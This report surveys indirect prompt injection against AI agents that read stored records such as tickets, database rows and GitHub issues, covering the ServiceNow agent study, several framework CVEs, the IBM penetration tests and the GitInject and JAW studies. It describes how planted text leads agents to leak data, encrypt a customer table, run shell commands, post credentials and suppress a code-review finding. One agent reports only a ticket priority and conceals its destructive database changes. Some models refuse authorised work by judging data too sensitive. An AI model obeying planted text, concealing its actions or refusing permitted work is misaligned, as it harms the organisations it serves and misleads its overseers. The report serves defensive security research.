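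The experimenters then labelled each document with its author and listed the permitted actions, which raised the pass rate to 49%. The models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but still failed more than a third of the authorised ones, sometimes because they judged the data too sensitive. These tests date from April and May 2026, so some newer models would probably do better.

Even a perfect external check that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised the rate only to 63%, because it can't make a model do authorised work. Such a check is also harder to build against planted text than against a user who asks for too much. Software can look up a user's permissions in a list, but to stop a stranger's document from directing the agent, it has to identify which text caused the tool call.

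### The ServiceNow study

In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that secures business software, published a study in which AI agents acted on planted text with an administrator's rights. Its researcher Aaron Costello ran the tests on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agents. He put two agents that ship with the product in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised incident tickets to categorise them. The other could read, create and update records across a whole family of tables. He also set up a low-privileged user who could create tickets but not read other people's.

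As that user, Costello filed a ticket with planted text in its description. The text described copying a specific confidential ticket's description into this one as a necessary part of the review, and told the agent it could look for other agents to help. The platform's access rules prevented the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

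The administrator then triggered the review. The categorising agent read the planted text and called the record-management agent, which fetched the confidential description and wrote it into the attacker's ticket. The attacker, a low-privileged user, owned that ticket and so could read the stolen text.

Both agents acted with the administrator's rights. AppOmni points out that Now Assist agents by default use the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the planted text. This follows the usual advice for preventing a confused deputy, which is to make the agent act as its user. That advice protects against a low-privilege user who invokes a more privileged agent, but not against a low-privilege author whose text reaches a privileged user's agent.

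In other tests, more complex planted text led an agent to assign the administrator role to a malicious user. Where the platform could send email, Costello could also get agents to email out record contents. These attacks escalated privileges and stole data through the agents' ordinary record and email functions, without running any of the attacker's code. ServiceNow administrators can run scripts on the platform, so the malicious user might then have used the new role to execute code.

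Three defaults made the recruitment possible:

- Both of the language models that customers could select supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another.
- Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team.
- Newly published agents were discoverable unless someone changed the setting.

The attack also depended on the tools running without human approval. AppOmni recommends supervising the execution of powerful tools and putting agents with different duties on separate teams.

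ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. CyberScoop also reported in January 2026 that ServiceNow had confirmed these were deliberate design choices. Costello agreed that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI", as The Hacker News quoted him, and found that alarming because the default configuration produced the behaviour. Each component worked as designed, yet someone who could only file tickets read a ticket that the access rules barred them from seeing.

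AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, and it didn't report how often planted tickets worked. Its study does show that the attack was possible in a widely sold product, even with the product's injection filter on. ServiceNow later removed the record-management agent after AppOmni reported a separate flaw in how the platform identified users. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that role masking is now a required setting for agents that run as the invoking user. An administrator holds nearly every role, so masking will help against this attack only if the approved list is short.

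### Text from an internal database

In the ServiceNow test, the planted text was in a ticket that an ordinary user had openly filed. In two studies by the security company Trend Micro, the planted text passes through a company's own database, where an agent may have even less reason to distrust it.

Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, built a test agent called Pandora that turned questions into database queries and summarised the results. In one scenario, a customer plants text in a free-text field such as feedback or delivery instructions. A customer service representative later asks for that customer's purchase history, and the query result includes the planted text. Instead of summarising the purchases, the model writes a phishing email that looks like a notice from the company's IT security staff, and the system sends it to employees. The attacker gains the credibility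 of an email sent from inside the company, as well as the use of the agent's database access.

Park also describes an attack on a cache that reuses stored answers for questions with similar meanings. A poisoned entry can reach anyone who asks a similar enough question. The attacker doesn't need to know who will read it, and each reader may have different rights.

SQL injection, an older kind of flaw, can make planted text look more trustworthy than it is. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* examined a sample program from Anthropic that connects agents to SQLite, a small database system. The program inserted input directly into database commands instead of using parameterised queries. In Trend Micro's example, an attacker uses a web form to submit a support ticket whose body contains text that the database treats as part of the command.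 That text creates an additional ticket, already marked "open", containing the attacker's instructions.

In the example, anyone can submit a ticket, so the attacker needs the database flaw only to set the ticket's status to "open". A safety check screens pending tickets for injections, but a ticket created as open skips it. The triage agent then treats the ticket as valid and follows its text, emailing a file of customer data to the attacker with the privileges of the company's email tool. The agent's designers have in effect treated "open" as evidence that the text is safe, when it only records where the ticket stands in the workflow.

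Trend Micro presented this as an illustration and did not report a real theft. Developers had copied the program more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on 29 May 2025, although many copies may never have been used for real work. Anthropic had labelled the code a reference implementation not meant for production. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope, and planned no patch.

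### Read-only agents

Giving the ticket reviewer read-only access would have stopped the theft in the ServiceNow study, because the attacker received the confidential text through a write to the attacker's own ticket. But an agent that can't write to records can still leak what it reads if it has a tool that transmits data, such as email. Surapani and colleagues list this combination as a separate threat. If the agent's only output is a summary for staff, the attacker probably can't steal anything.

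Read-only access should also be enforced by the database account's permissions, not just by the tool. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that another of Anthropic's sample programs, for the PostgreSQL database, ran each query in a read-only mode that a crafted query could escape and then change or delete data. After Anthropic deprecated the package, it was still getting 21,000 downloads a week. Using a database account without write permission would have prevented those changes. An attacker could still have made other users' queries fail, because users shared connections and a query could alter a connection's settings.

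### Authors and readers with equal rights

If the author and the reader have exactly the same rights, planted text gives the author no new access. Hardy's notion of a confused deputy then no longer fits, but the text is still a prompt injection. Suppose one administrator plants text that leads a second administrator's agent to delete a file. The first could have deleted it directly, but this way the deletion is logged under the second administrator's name. The same trick could get around a rule that two people must approve a payment.

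Colleagues of equal rank also seldom have identical rights. At SudoBench's fictional consulting firm, staff of any seniority can open files only for the clients they work with. In some scenarios, a document from a verified colleague contains a request for an action outside the listed permissions. Siu and colleagues found that models handled 6.2% of these scenario pairs correctly with no information about authority, and 50.2% when given the list of permitted actions.

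### Harmless agents that can call powerful ones

The categorising agent in the ServiceNow study was dangerous because it could reach an agent that wrote records. A review of only its own tools would have missed this. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a compromised agent with few privileges can forge a message that a more privileged agent accepts as legitimate and acts on. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this is easier because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

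Access rules between agents may not stop the request either. For each agent in a chain, ServiceNow's platform checks access against the identity that the previous agent ran as, not the person who started the chain. If an early agent runs as a powerful AI user, the later checks apply to that AI user, so an ordinary employee could trigger actions by agents they have no permission to invoke.

A security review should therefore treat the ticket reader as having the tools of every agent it can reach, directly or through another agent. If one of those agents has a shell, a stranger who files a ticket may be two messages away from running commands.

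## When a manipulated agent can run code

Prompt injection can lead to a wrong answer, an unauthorised tool call or code execution, but accounts of it often fail to distinguish these outcomes. An agent that follows instructions planted in a ticket does not necessarily execute code.

In the nightly review, a wrong answer might be a summary that puts the attacker's ticket first or repeats a false explanation of why the payment page is down. It has no further effect unless a member of staff believes it. Emailing a customer's record to the ticket's author would be an unauthorised tool call. The email tool works as designed, and the attacker can do only what that tool allows. In code execution, the agent's shell runs a program the attacker chose, so the attacker can do anything the shell's account can do, including things nobody considered when setting up the agent.

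OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has separate entries for "Tool Misuse" and "Unexpected Code Execution" in its top ten for agents. The two leave different evidence. If an attacker may have run code through an agent, Microsoft (2026) advises searching the host machine for suspicious new processes, outbound connections and files left behind to run again. Misusing an agent's email tool to send an unauthorised message leaves only an ordinary entry in the mail log.

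### A test for code execution

An incident counts as remote code execution if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Did a shell, interpreter or similar program on the machine execute text or a file whose content the outsider determined?
- Could the outsider have substituted a different program, instead of picking from operations that the tool's designer had listed?
- Did the outsider lack the right to run programs there?

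Suppose the ticket reviewer has a tool that restarts any one of three named services. If a planted ticket makes the agent restart a healthy service, the attacker has caused an unauthorised tool call but not code execution, because they could only choose among three options. Researchers often demonstrate code execution by opening the calculator on the target machine. This is harmless, but it counts as code execution because the same method could run any other program. If the agent's summary recommends the attacker's command and an engineer types it in, the attacker's code has run, but the agent itself only gave a wrong answer.

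Free-form SQL is harder to classify because a database query is itself a small program. The usual convention is to treat a query that reads or changes data as misuse of a database tool, however destructive it is, and a query that makes the database server start an operating-system program as code execution.

### Six conditions

An execution point is a place where text chosen by the model runs as code. A planted record gives an outsider useful code execution only if all of the following hold:

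1. The attacker can write to a store that the organisation keeps.
2. The text survives there, either in its own words or in a summary that preserves its effect.
3. A reading agent loads it into its prompt.
4. The model complies, by obeying the text or by believing it.
5. Text chosen by the model reaches an execution point.
6. The execution point runs with rights worth having.

Strictly, code execution has happened once the first five hold, and the sixth determines what it is worth to the attacker. The overall chance is a product:

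P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the probability that its condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. In a public ticket queue, the first three are probably close to 1. The fourth depends on the model and the attacker's wording, and an attacker who files more tickets gets more chances to succeed at this step. The last two depend mostly on how the organisation has configured the agent. If p₅ is 0, then P is 0 no matter how many tickets the attacker files.

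The attack on the ticket review depends on a stranger being able to file a ticket. If only staff can file tickets, the stranger can't submit the injected text directly. Few companies can impose this limit, since the form exists for people outside the company, and an employee may still paste the text into a ticket from a customer's email.

If the form saves only a product name and a fault code, both picked from menus, the attacker's sentences never reach the table. The company could also keep the free-text description but leave it out of the nightly query, so the planted text stays in the database and has no effect. Either change also keeps useful detail from the agent, because customers usually explain the fault in the description.

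If the model recognises the planted text and flags the ticket, the attack chain stops for that night, but the attacker can file a reworded ticket the next day. Whether the model complies is the only condition in the chain that depends on its judgement.

If the company removes every execution point, the agent cannot run code even if it fully complies with the injected instructions. The model may request a shell command, but the harness has no such tool and returns an error. The attacker can still misuse the remaining tools. The company also has to remove the execution points of every agent that the ticket reviewer can reach.

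Finally, the company might keep the shell but run it in a sandbox with no passwords, customer data or network connection. The attacker's program would still run, but there would be nothing for it to steal.

### Shells and interpreters

Security researchers call a flaw "taint-style" when untrusted input flows into a sensitive operation. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reviews recent work and concludes that language models may become a new source of untrusted input to dangerous functions already present in software. In the simplest example in OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a program passes the model's output directly to a system shell.

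A shell tool is the easiest execution point to spot, because its purpose is to run commands. MS-Agent, an agent framework from ModelScope, has a shell tool with a filter that checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns. The CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (March 2026) reported that attackers could get commands past the filter, a flaw publicly listed as CVE-2026-2256. These commands run with the permissions of the MS-Agent process.

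The center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, received no patch or statement from the vendor. In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) still listed no fix. The center advised using MS-Agent only with trusted or checked content, restricting the process's rights, and replacing the list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones. The permitted list also needs care because many ordinary programs can start other programs.

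Some agents answer questions by writing a short program and running it. Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building language-model applications, has a CSV Agent component that runs Python written by the model. This component has needed two fixes. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-41264* describes the earlier flaw, in which Flowise ran the model's Python without a proper sandbox. Anyone who could send prompts to the application could therefore run commands on the server, even without logging in. Flowise fixed this in version 3.1.0.

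Dre Cura, a researcher at Trend Micro's TrendAI group, then found a way to attack version 3.1.1. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), a validator checked the model's script against a list of forbidden operations, but a malicious script could get past it and run without a sandbox in Pyodide, a version of Python built for browsers and JavaScript programs. Version 3.1.3 fixes the flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) dates Cura's report to 23 April and the coordinated publication to 9 September.

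CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, had an interpreter tool that was supposed to run Python inside a Docker container, an isolated environment for running software. When the tool couldn't reach Docker, it silently switched to a weaker sandbox, from which code could escape. The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) records that CrewAI first planned to block more Python modules in the weaker sandbox. CrewAI later removed the interpreter and recommended external sandbox services.

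CrewAI's documentation had described the fallback, but an administrator could still easily miss it. The company with the ticket reviewer might test its sandbox at installation and lose it months later when Docker stops. A safer design runs no code when the sandbox is missing.

### Databases that start programs

An agent with no shell may still be able to run code through its database. Several database systems can start programs on their own server, or read and write its files, if the account in use has the necessary privilege. Langroid, a framework for language-model applications, includes a component called SQLChatAgent that executes SQL written by the model. According to *CVE-2026-25879 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker who can shape the agent's input can make the database server run commands if SQLChatAgent uses an account with this kind of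 privilege.

That input includes data returned to the model, so a planted ticket is a plausible route. The agent would query the ticket table, the result would contain the attacker's text, and the model's next query would start a program. The published demonstration, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) reproduces, was simpler because the agent's own user typed the malicious request. The agent had logged in to the database under the default administrator's name.

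Langroid 0.63.0 parses each query before running it and by default accepts only SELECT statements, which retrieve data. A SELECT statement can still call functions, some of which reach outside the database, so the developers added a list of forbidden patterns. In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) described how attackers could write a forbidden function call in a form the list didn't match. This let them read files on the server again, but not run commands.

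Before version 0.65.1, the list compared patterns with the raw query text. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760* explains that the new version looks up function names in the parsed query instead. Su and Wassermann parsed queries in 2006 for similar reasons, but their tool could mark which part of a query came from the user. When a model writes the whole query, there is no trusted part to compare it with, so software can only limit the kinds of query the agent may run. If the agent's database account lacks the special privileges, the database can't start programs whatever the model writes.

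### Tools that evaluate their arguments

A tool that looks harmless can also execute code. To demonstrate a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, the company's security researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When the agent's model called a search function with a city name, the framework inserted the name into a line of Python and evaluated that line to filter the hotels. Python code in the city name therefore became part of the program, much as text from a form field becomes part of a command in SQL injection.

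The framework's developers had anticipated this and added a validator that parsed the line, accepted only one type of expression and rejected a list of dangerous names. The line then ran without access to Python's usual built-in functions. The researchers still bypassed these protections, because Python offers many ways to reach the same operation and the list didn't cover them all. With a single prompt, they opened the calculator on the machine running the agent.

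The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected agents whose search tool used the framework's in-memory data store with default settings. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists avoiding that store in production as a workaround. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw mostly with an allowlist. The filter may contain only comparisons, arithmetic and similar elements, approved functions and the one variable it needs. The fix still blocks some dangerous attributes by name.

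A developer reviewing this agent's tools would have seen a hotel search and no shell. Microsoft advises treating every tool parameter that the model can influence as the attacker's input. For the ticket reviewer, that means checking how each tool uses its arguments, including tools that only search.

### Files and packages that run later

The attacker's code doesn't have to run during the agent's session. Microsoft found a second flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592. It affected a plugin that ran Python inside an isolated cloud sandbox and used a helper function to copy files from the sandbox to the host machine. In the .NET version, developers had accidentally exposed this function to the model as a tool, and nothing restricted where it could save a file.

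An injected prompt could therefore make the agent write a malicious script in the sandbox, where it was harmless, and then copy it to a folder whose contents Windows runs when a user signs in. The sandbox itself worked, but the agent had a function that could copy files out of it. Version 1.71.0 hides that function from the model and checks where files may be copied.

Any tool that writes files can lead to code execution if another program later runs those files. Installing a package can also run code, because many packages contain scripts that run during installation. Even a tool that accepts only a package name can run an attacker's code, because the attacker can publish a package and plant an error report that recommends it. Restricting the agent to a list of approved packages is safer than turning off installation scripts, which may only delay the problem until the agent uses the package.

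### Whether stored text was the route

Most of these flaws show that text chosen by a model can become running code, but they provide less evidence about whether text from a saved record can do so.

| Execution point | Route described | Stored text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent shell tool | A chat prompt, or outside content that the agent processes | Possible | CERT Coordination Center |
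| Flowise CSV Agent | A prompt sent to the application | Not mentioned | GitLab |
| CrewAI interpreter | Direct or indirect prompt injection | Possible | CERT Coordination Center |
| Langroid SQLChatAgent | A direct prompt in the demonstration, with returned data named as another route | Possible | GitLab |
| Semantic Kernel search filter | A direct prompt in the demonstration | Possible | Microsoft |
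| Semantic Kernel file download | An injected prompt | Possible | Microsoft |

None of these six cases includes a demonstration with a planted record. The execution point would behave the same way however the text arrived, but the model might respond differently. In the Langroid demonstration, the request came from the agent's own user, whose instructions a model normally follows. A model might treat the same words in a stranger's ticket as suspicious, and nobody has published data on how often models comply when the request is planted in a record.

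Two other cases show that outside text can be enough. Chu reports that Maloyan and colleagues documented a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let text in project files make the coding agent run arbitrary shell commands during routine work. The text could be in the documentation of other software that the project used. Project files are stored data, so this attack is similar to a planted ticket. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, an open-source interface for prototyping agents, that started with untrusted web content.

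The six conditions are a better guide to an organisation's risk than severity scores, because the organisation can check them against its own set-up. GitLab lists both Langroid flaws at 9.8 out of 10, although the earlier one requires a privileged database account and the later one only lets an attacker read files. It lists the MS-Agent flaw at 6.5, although that agent has a general-purpose shell.

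### Is prompt injection the same as code execution?

Some security advice treats prompt injection as nearly equivalent to code execution. This is sensible for an agent with a reachable execution point, because the model is then the only barrier between a stranger's text and the machine, and models sometimes follow injected instructions. Microsoft concludes that "your LLM is not a security boundary". Lynch (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a presentation from NVIDIA's AI red team, likewise tells developers to assume that attackers may control the model and to choose its tools accordingly.

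Developers can check the model's output before it is executed, but such checks have often failed. MS-Agent, Flowise and Semantic Kernel all checked the output against a blocklist, and attackers could bypass every one. Langroid's first fix also included a blocklist, which failed too. Checks that permit only a small set of known operations should hold up better, though they limit what the agent can do.

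However, the equation does not hold in general, because many agents have no execution point. It can also mislead defenders into thinking that an agent without one is safe. Trend Micro's TrendAI group has published three experiments in which planted text did serious damage without any code execution.

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park gives the name "return-to-tool" to a form of indirect prompt injection in which planted text makes an agent use its authorised tools against the party it serves. The name refers to return-oriented programming, an older technique in which attackers string together fragments of a program's own code instead of supplying their own.

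One experiment in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* closely resembles the nightly review. A scheduled job had an agent read the newest support ticket in a PostgreSQL database and assign it a priority, with no human involved. The agent ran on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and its database account could also change the customer table. The attacker submitted a ticket through the public form.

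The agent turned on the database's built-in encryption feature and replaced every customer's email address with text encrypted using a passphrase from the ticket. It then set the ticket's priority as usual. Its standing instructions barred it from explaining database operations, so it reported only the priority. At a real company, customers would no longer be able to log in by email or reset their passwords. The attack did what ransomware does without running a malicious program, so a search for suspicious processes would find nothing.

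The company might recover the passphrase from the database's log of changes. Managed database services typically keep these logs for days, but a busy self-hosted PostgreSQL server with default settings may recycle them within hours.

TrendAI used ChatGPT to help write the ticket and needed seven versions to get one that worked reliably. It reproduced the attack with six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but published no success rates. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the experiment is better evidence of what the agent's permissions made possible than of how often a current model would follow the injected instructions.

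In another experiment, a ticket led a support agent to read a table of login tokens and other access keys, then post them in comments that the attacker could see. The attack took two database calls. The agent's connection was supposed to be read-only, but it relied on Anthropic's sample program, and Datadog had already shown how to escape that program's read-only mode. A ready-made package of the program was downloaded more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a public software library. Docker removed it after TrendAI reported the problem in January 2026. Before agents, few people would have typed the odd query needed to trigger the flaw, but an agent may run it because a ticket contains instructions to do so.

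The remaining experiment used an identity-checking system of the kind banks use. An attacker uploaded a passport image containing hidden instructions. Software extracted the text from the image and saved it in a database, and an agent later read that text to find the passport details. The agent copied other customers' details into the attacker's record, and the website displayed them to the attacker for confirmation.

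TrendAI tested 200 versions of the planted text on each of 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. It reports that most major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one version. A vendor would meet this low threshold with a single partial leak in hundreds of runs.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* argues that neither containers nor ordinary role-based permissions stop these attacks, because the agent uses only tools and tables it has permission to use. The paper is right about containers, which limit what a program can reach but not how the agent uses its approved tools. However, it overstates the case against permissions. An agent that sets ticket priorities doesn't need to change customers' email addresses, and limiting its account to the priority field would have prevented the encryption. The passport agent is harder to restrict,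 because its job requires access to the table that also holds other customers' records.

In both the encryption experiment and the Langroid flaw, the model could write its own SQL, and the main difference was what the database account had permission to do. If the ticket agent's account can also start programs on the database server, an attacker who could use a ticket to encrypt the customer table could use one to run their own code instead.

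## Agents that review issues and code submitted by strangers

Public software projects can meet all six conditions for code execution. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, anyone with a free account can go to a public project and open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Both stay on the site unless someone deletes them. Many projects now run an agent that reads each new issue or pull request, and the agent often has a shell because checking a bug report or code change can involve running commands.

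GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start these agents without human involvement. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists the steps to run and the event that triggers them, such as a new issue, a comment, a label or a pull request. GitHub then runs the steps on a temporary machine. Developers call this kind of automation CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), which they first used to test code and publish releases. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

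The temporary machine usually holds credentials. GitHub gives each job a token for the repository (the project's store of code), and maintainers can add secrets, such as the language model's API key or a token for publishing releases. When a pull request comes from a stranger's copy of the repository, the standard trigger withholds these secrets, but the pull_request_target trigger supplies them. Projects that want an agent to review strangers' code automatically have a reason to use pull_request_target, because the agent can't call its model without a key.

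### IBM's test of a bug-fixing assistant

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, but the IBM team tested proprietary products, which go through stricter review and might therefore have been safer. One product was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs reported in GitHub issues.

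The assistant started work when a developer put a special tag on an issue. In its localization stage, one or more agents received the issue, all its comments and a copy of the repository, then looked for the faulty code and described a fix in words. A judging component chose the best answer, which the assistant posted as a comment. If the developer had turned on editing and applied an editing tag, more agents turned that description into code changes. A judge model picked one, which a developer could review and approve.

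The team considered two kinds of attacker. A "contributor" can at most read the code and open issues, so they have to plant text in an issue and wait for an owner to tag it. An "owner" has write access to a repository enrolled with the assistant, so they can tag their own issues and store malicious files for the assistant to find.

Both could run code of their choice on the platform that hosted the assistant. The localization agents had a terminal tool, and planted text in an issue could make them use it. The developers had restricted this tool to commands that came up often in benchmark runs, banned some dangerous options and blocked the redirection of output. The restrictions failed in several ways:

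- Some permitted commands had little-known features that start other programs.
- The developers had banned one dangerous option but missed another that did nearly the same thing.
- When a command matched the permitted list, the filter skipped the forbidden list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

Permitted lists are usually the safer kind, but this one included general-purpose utilities.

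The testers then opened a reverse shell, a connection from the company's machine to one they controlled that let them run further commands. The container running the assistant had no effective sandbox and could reach internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of the repositories enrolled with the assistant. A stranger's issue on one project could therefore expose the code of other projects.

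The company's monitoring never raised an alarm. Its developers had relied on cloud infrastructure built for ordinary applications, which looked for anomalies such as activity from outside addresses, but the attack's commands came from a trusted internal service. The company also didn't always log the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and those gaps would have made it harder to work out why the agent had misbehaved.

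A contributor could do damage without using the terminal to break out. The assistant checked a reported bug by comparing the error messages in the issue with the code, without trying to reproduce the bug. When the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. The testers could invent an error and get the assistant to change its own copy of the code to match, which distorted the fix it recommended. The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an injection failed, so an attacker could practise on their own repository before trying someone else's.

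Eykholt and colleagues worked on an isolated copy of the service and report no harm to customers. Access to the source code sped up their work, though they think a determined outsider could have learned much the same by watching the assistant's replies. They give no success rates, and the assistant ran on open-source models that are now old. A newer model might follow fewer of the planted instructions, but the filter and the container would be just as weak against those it did follow.

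The other test, of a platform for building chatbots, found similar problems. The model identified a program as possibly unsafe but ran it anyway. The test shows weak isolation, but it didn't involve a planted record because the attacker was a user of the platform.

### Does tagging an issue amount to consent?

After the test, the IBM team asked the assistant's developers what protections they had added. The developers answered that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This is partly reasonable, because the tag is a deliberate act by someone with authority over the repository, and requiring it stops strangers from starting the agent themselves.

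But the person who applies the tag may not see everything the agent reads. GitHub displays a formatted version of an issue, while the agent receives the raw text. The formatting language lets an author include text that never appears on the page. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions this way, and the displayed issue showed only blank space where they were, so an owner could read the whole page carefully and still approve the instructions without seeing them.

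The text can also change after the owner has read it. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who posts something harmless, waits for an authorised person to start the agent, and edits the post before the agent fetches it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Showing owners the raw text would reveal hidden instructions but wouldn't prevent this attack. The system would also have to give the agent the exact version that the owner approved.

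Even a fully informed repository owner has the right to accept risks only to that repository, not to the hosting company or to the other projects whose code was in the company's storage. If the owner is the attacker, the consent is worthless, because the attacker applies the tag.

Stripping all hidden text before the agent reads an issue would help, but would also break some legitimate uses. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched about 145 million GitHub issues, pull requests, comments and README files (projects' introductory pages) for hidden text addressed to agents. It confirmed 2,281 cases in issues, pull requests and comments, or about 16 per million. Besides attacks, these included text that restricts what agents may do, text that steers what they write, and markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

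### Attacks on live workflows

IBM's assistant needed a tag to start, but many GitHub workflows start an agent as soon as a stranger posts something. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test these fully automated workflows. For each test, GitInject creates a temporary repository, installs a real workflow, submits the planted text through an ordinary GitHub event, checks what happened and then deletes the repository. The team owned every repository and paid for every model call, so the attacks harmed no outsiders.

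The researchers tried eleven named attacks on five workflows, which ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Some attacks applied to several workflows, making 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 of these worked with at least one model. New issues, comments and pull requests triggered the workflows. The agents' permissions ranged from a few commands for reading files to an unrestricted shell.

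Coding agents look for an instruction file in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and treat it as guidance from the project's owners. When a workflow loads a stranger's pull request for review, it also loads any instruction file the stranger has added, and the agent follows those instructions while reviewing the stranger's code.

The table shows how many attacks worked on each model through each route, excluding attacks meant only to run up the owner's bill.

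| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file in a pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

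One of the instruction-file attacks stole credentials. The workflow step that downloads the repository often saves GitHub's token in a file on the machine, and the planted instructions were to find the token and post it in a public comment. On Google's workflow, the same method also exposed the model key. On each Gemini model, the instructions for stealing that key succeeded in all five runs when they were in the instruction file and failed in all five when they were in the pull request's description. The researchers had switched this workflow to the trigger that supplies secrets, so the theft of the model key doesn't apply to Google's default set-up.

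The other attack distorted the agent's review of the code. A pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file saying that another team reviewed that kind of code. Claude followed the file and didn't mention the flaw, but it did report the flaw when the file was absent.

The team tried two attacks that planted text in issues, each on three workflows, and only one of the six combinations worked. In that case, an assistant from Cline running GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, posted a list of the owner's private repositories. Anyone who could comment on an issue could start this assistant.

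These failures are limited evidence of safety because Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times per model. Every GitHub result was either five successes or five failures. An attack with a true success rate of 43% would still fail five times in a row about 6% of the time, so five failures don't rule out a rate that high. Varying the wording of the attacks made little difference, but the team tested this with only one model and kept the attacker's goal the same.

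Simulated tests would have missed many of these attacks. The researchers ran 69 of the attack cases, 14 of which had worked on real GitHub machines, through three existing benchmarks that imitate tool calls. AgentDojo predicted four of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none, because the simulated machines didn't contain the credentials left on real ones. Real systems also block attacks that a simulator might allow. In one case, a false error log led Claude to move a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs from the owner's account. When the team repeated the attack from a stranger's account, GitHub's rules prevented the workflow from starting.

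Isbarov and colleagues also tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that worked | Ordinary reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't save GitHub's token on the machine | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
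| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three changes above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Not saving the token takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests. Restricting the agent's tools can't prevent a corrupted review, because leaving something out is enough to corrupt it. The author filter stopped every attack, but it also denied strangers the automatic reviews the workflow was meant to provide.

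### How many real workflows are exposed

GitInject tested a handful of configurations in depth. Fendley and colleagues searched for vulnerable workflows already in use. They collected 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 templates for n8n, a service that automates business tasks. Using their tool, JAW, they found that an outsider could hijack 4,174 of the GitHub workflows and eight of the templates.

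JAW first works out whether an outsider can trigger the agent and what their post must contain. It then runs the workflow with marked text to trace how it reaches the model, and tests the agent's tools to find their actual limits. Finally, a language model writes planted text, tests it on the workflow and revises it after each failure. For GitHub workflows, the team ran these tests in private copies with fake secrets. The 4,174 workflows were open to attack, but the tests did not show whether criminals had attacked any of them.

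The hijackable workflows relied on 15 popular GitHub Actions, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen CLI and Cursor CLI. Triggers included issue comments, pull requests and labels, and the usual result was stolen credentials. One workflow, in the repository of the Python tool Streamlit, started when someone labelled an issue, much as IBM's assistant did. Another was in the repository of sample servers for the Model Context Protocol. On n8n, chat messages could lead to SQL injection and, in one template, to the execution of shell commands.

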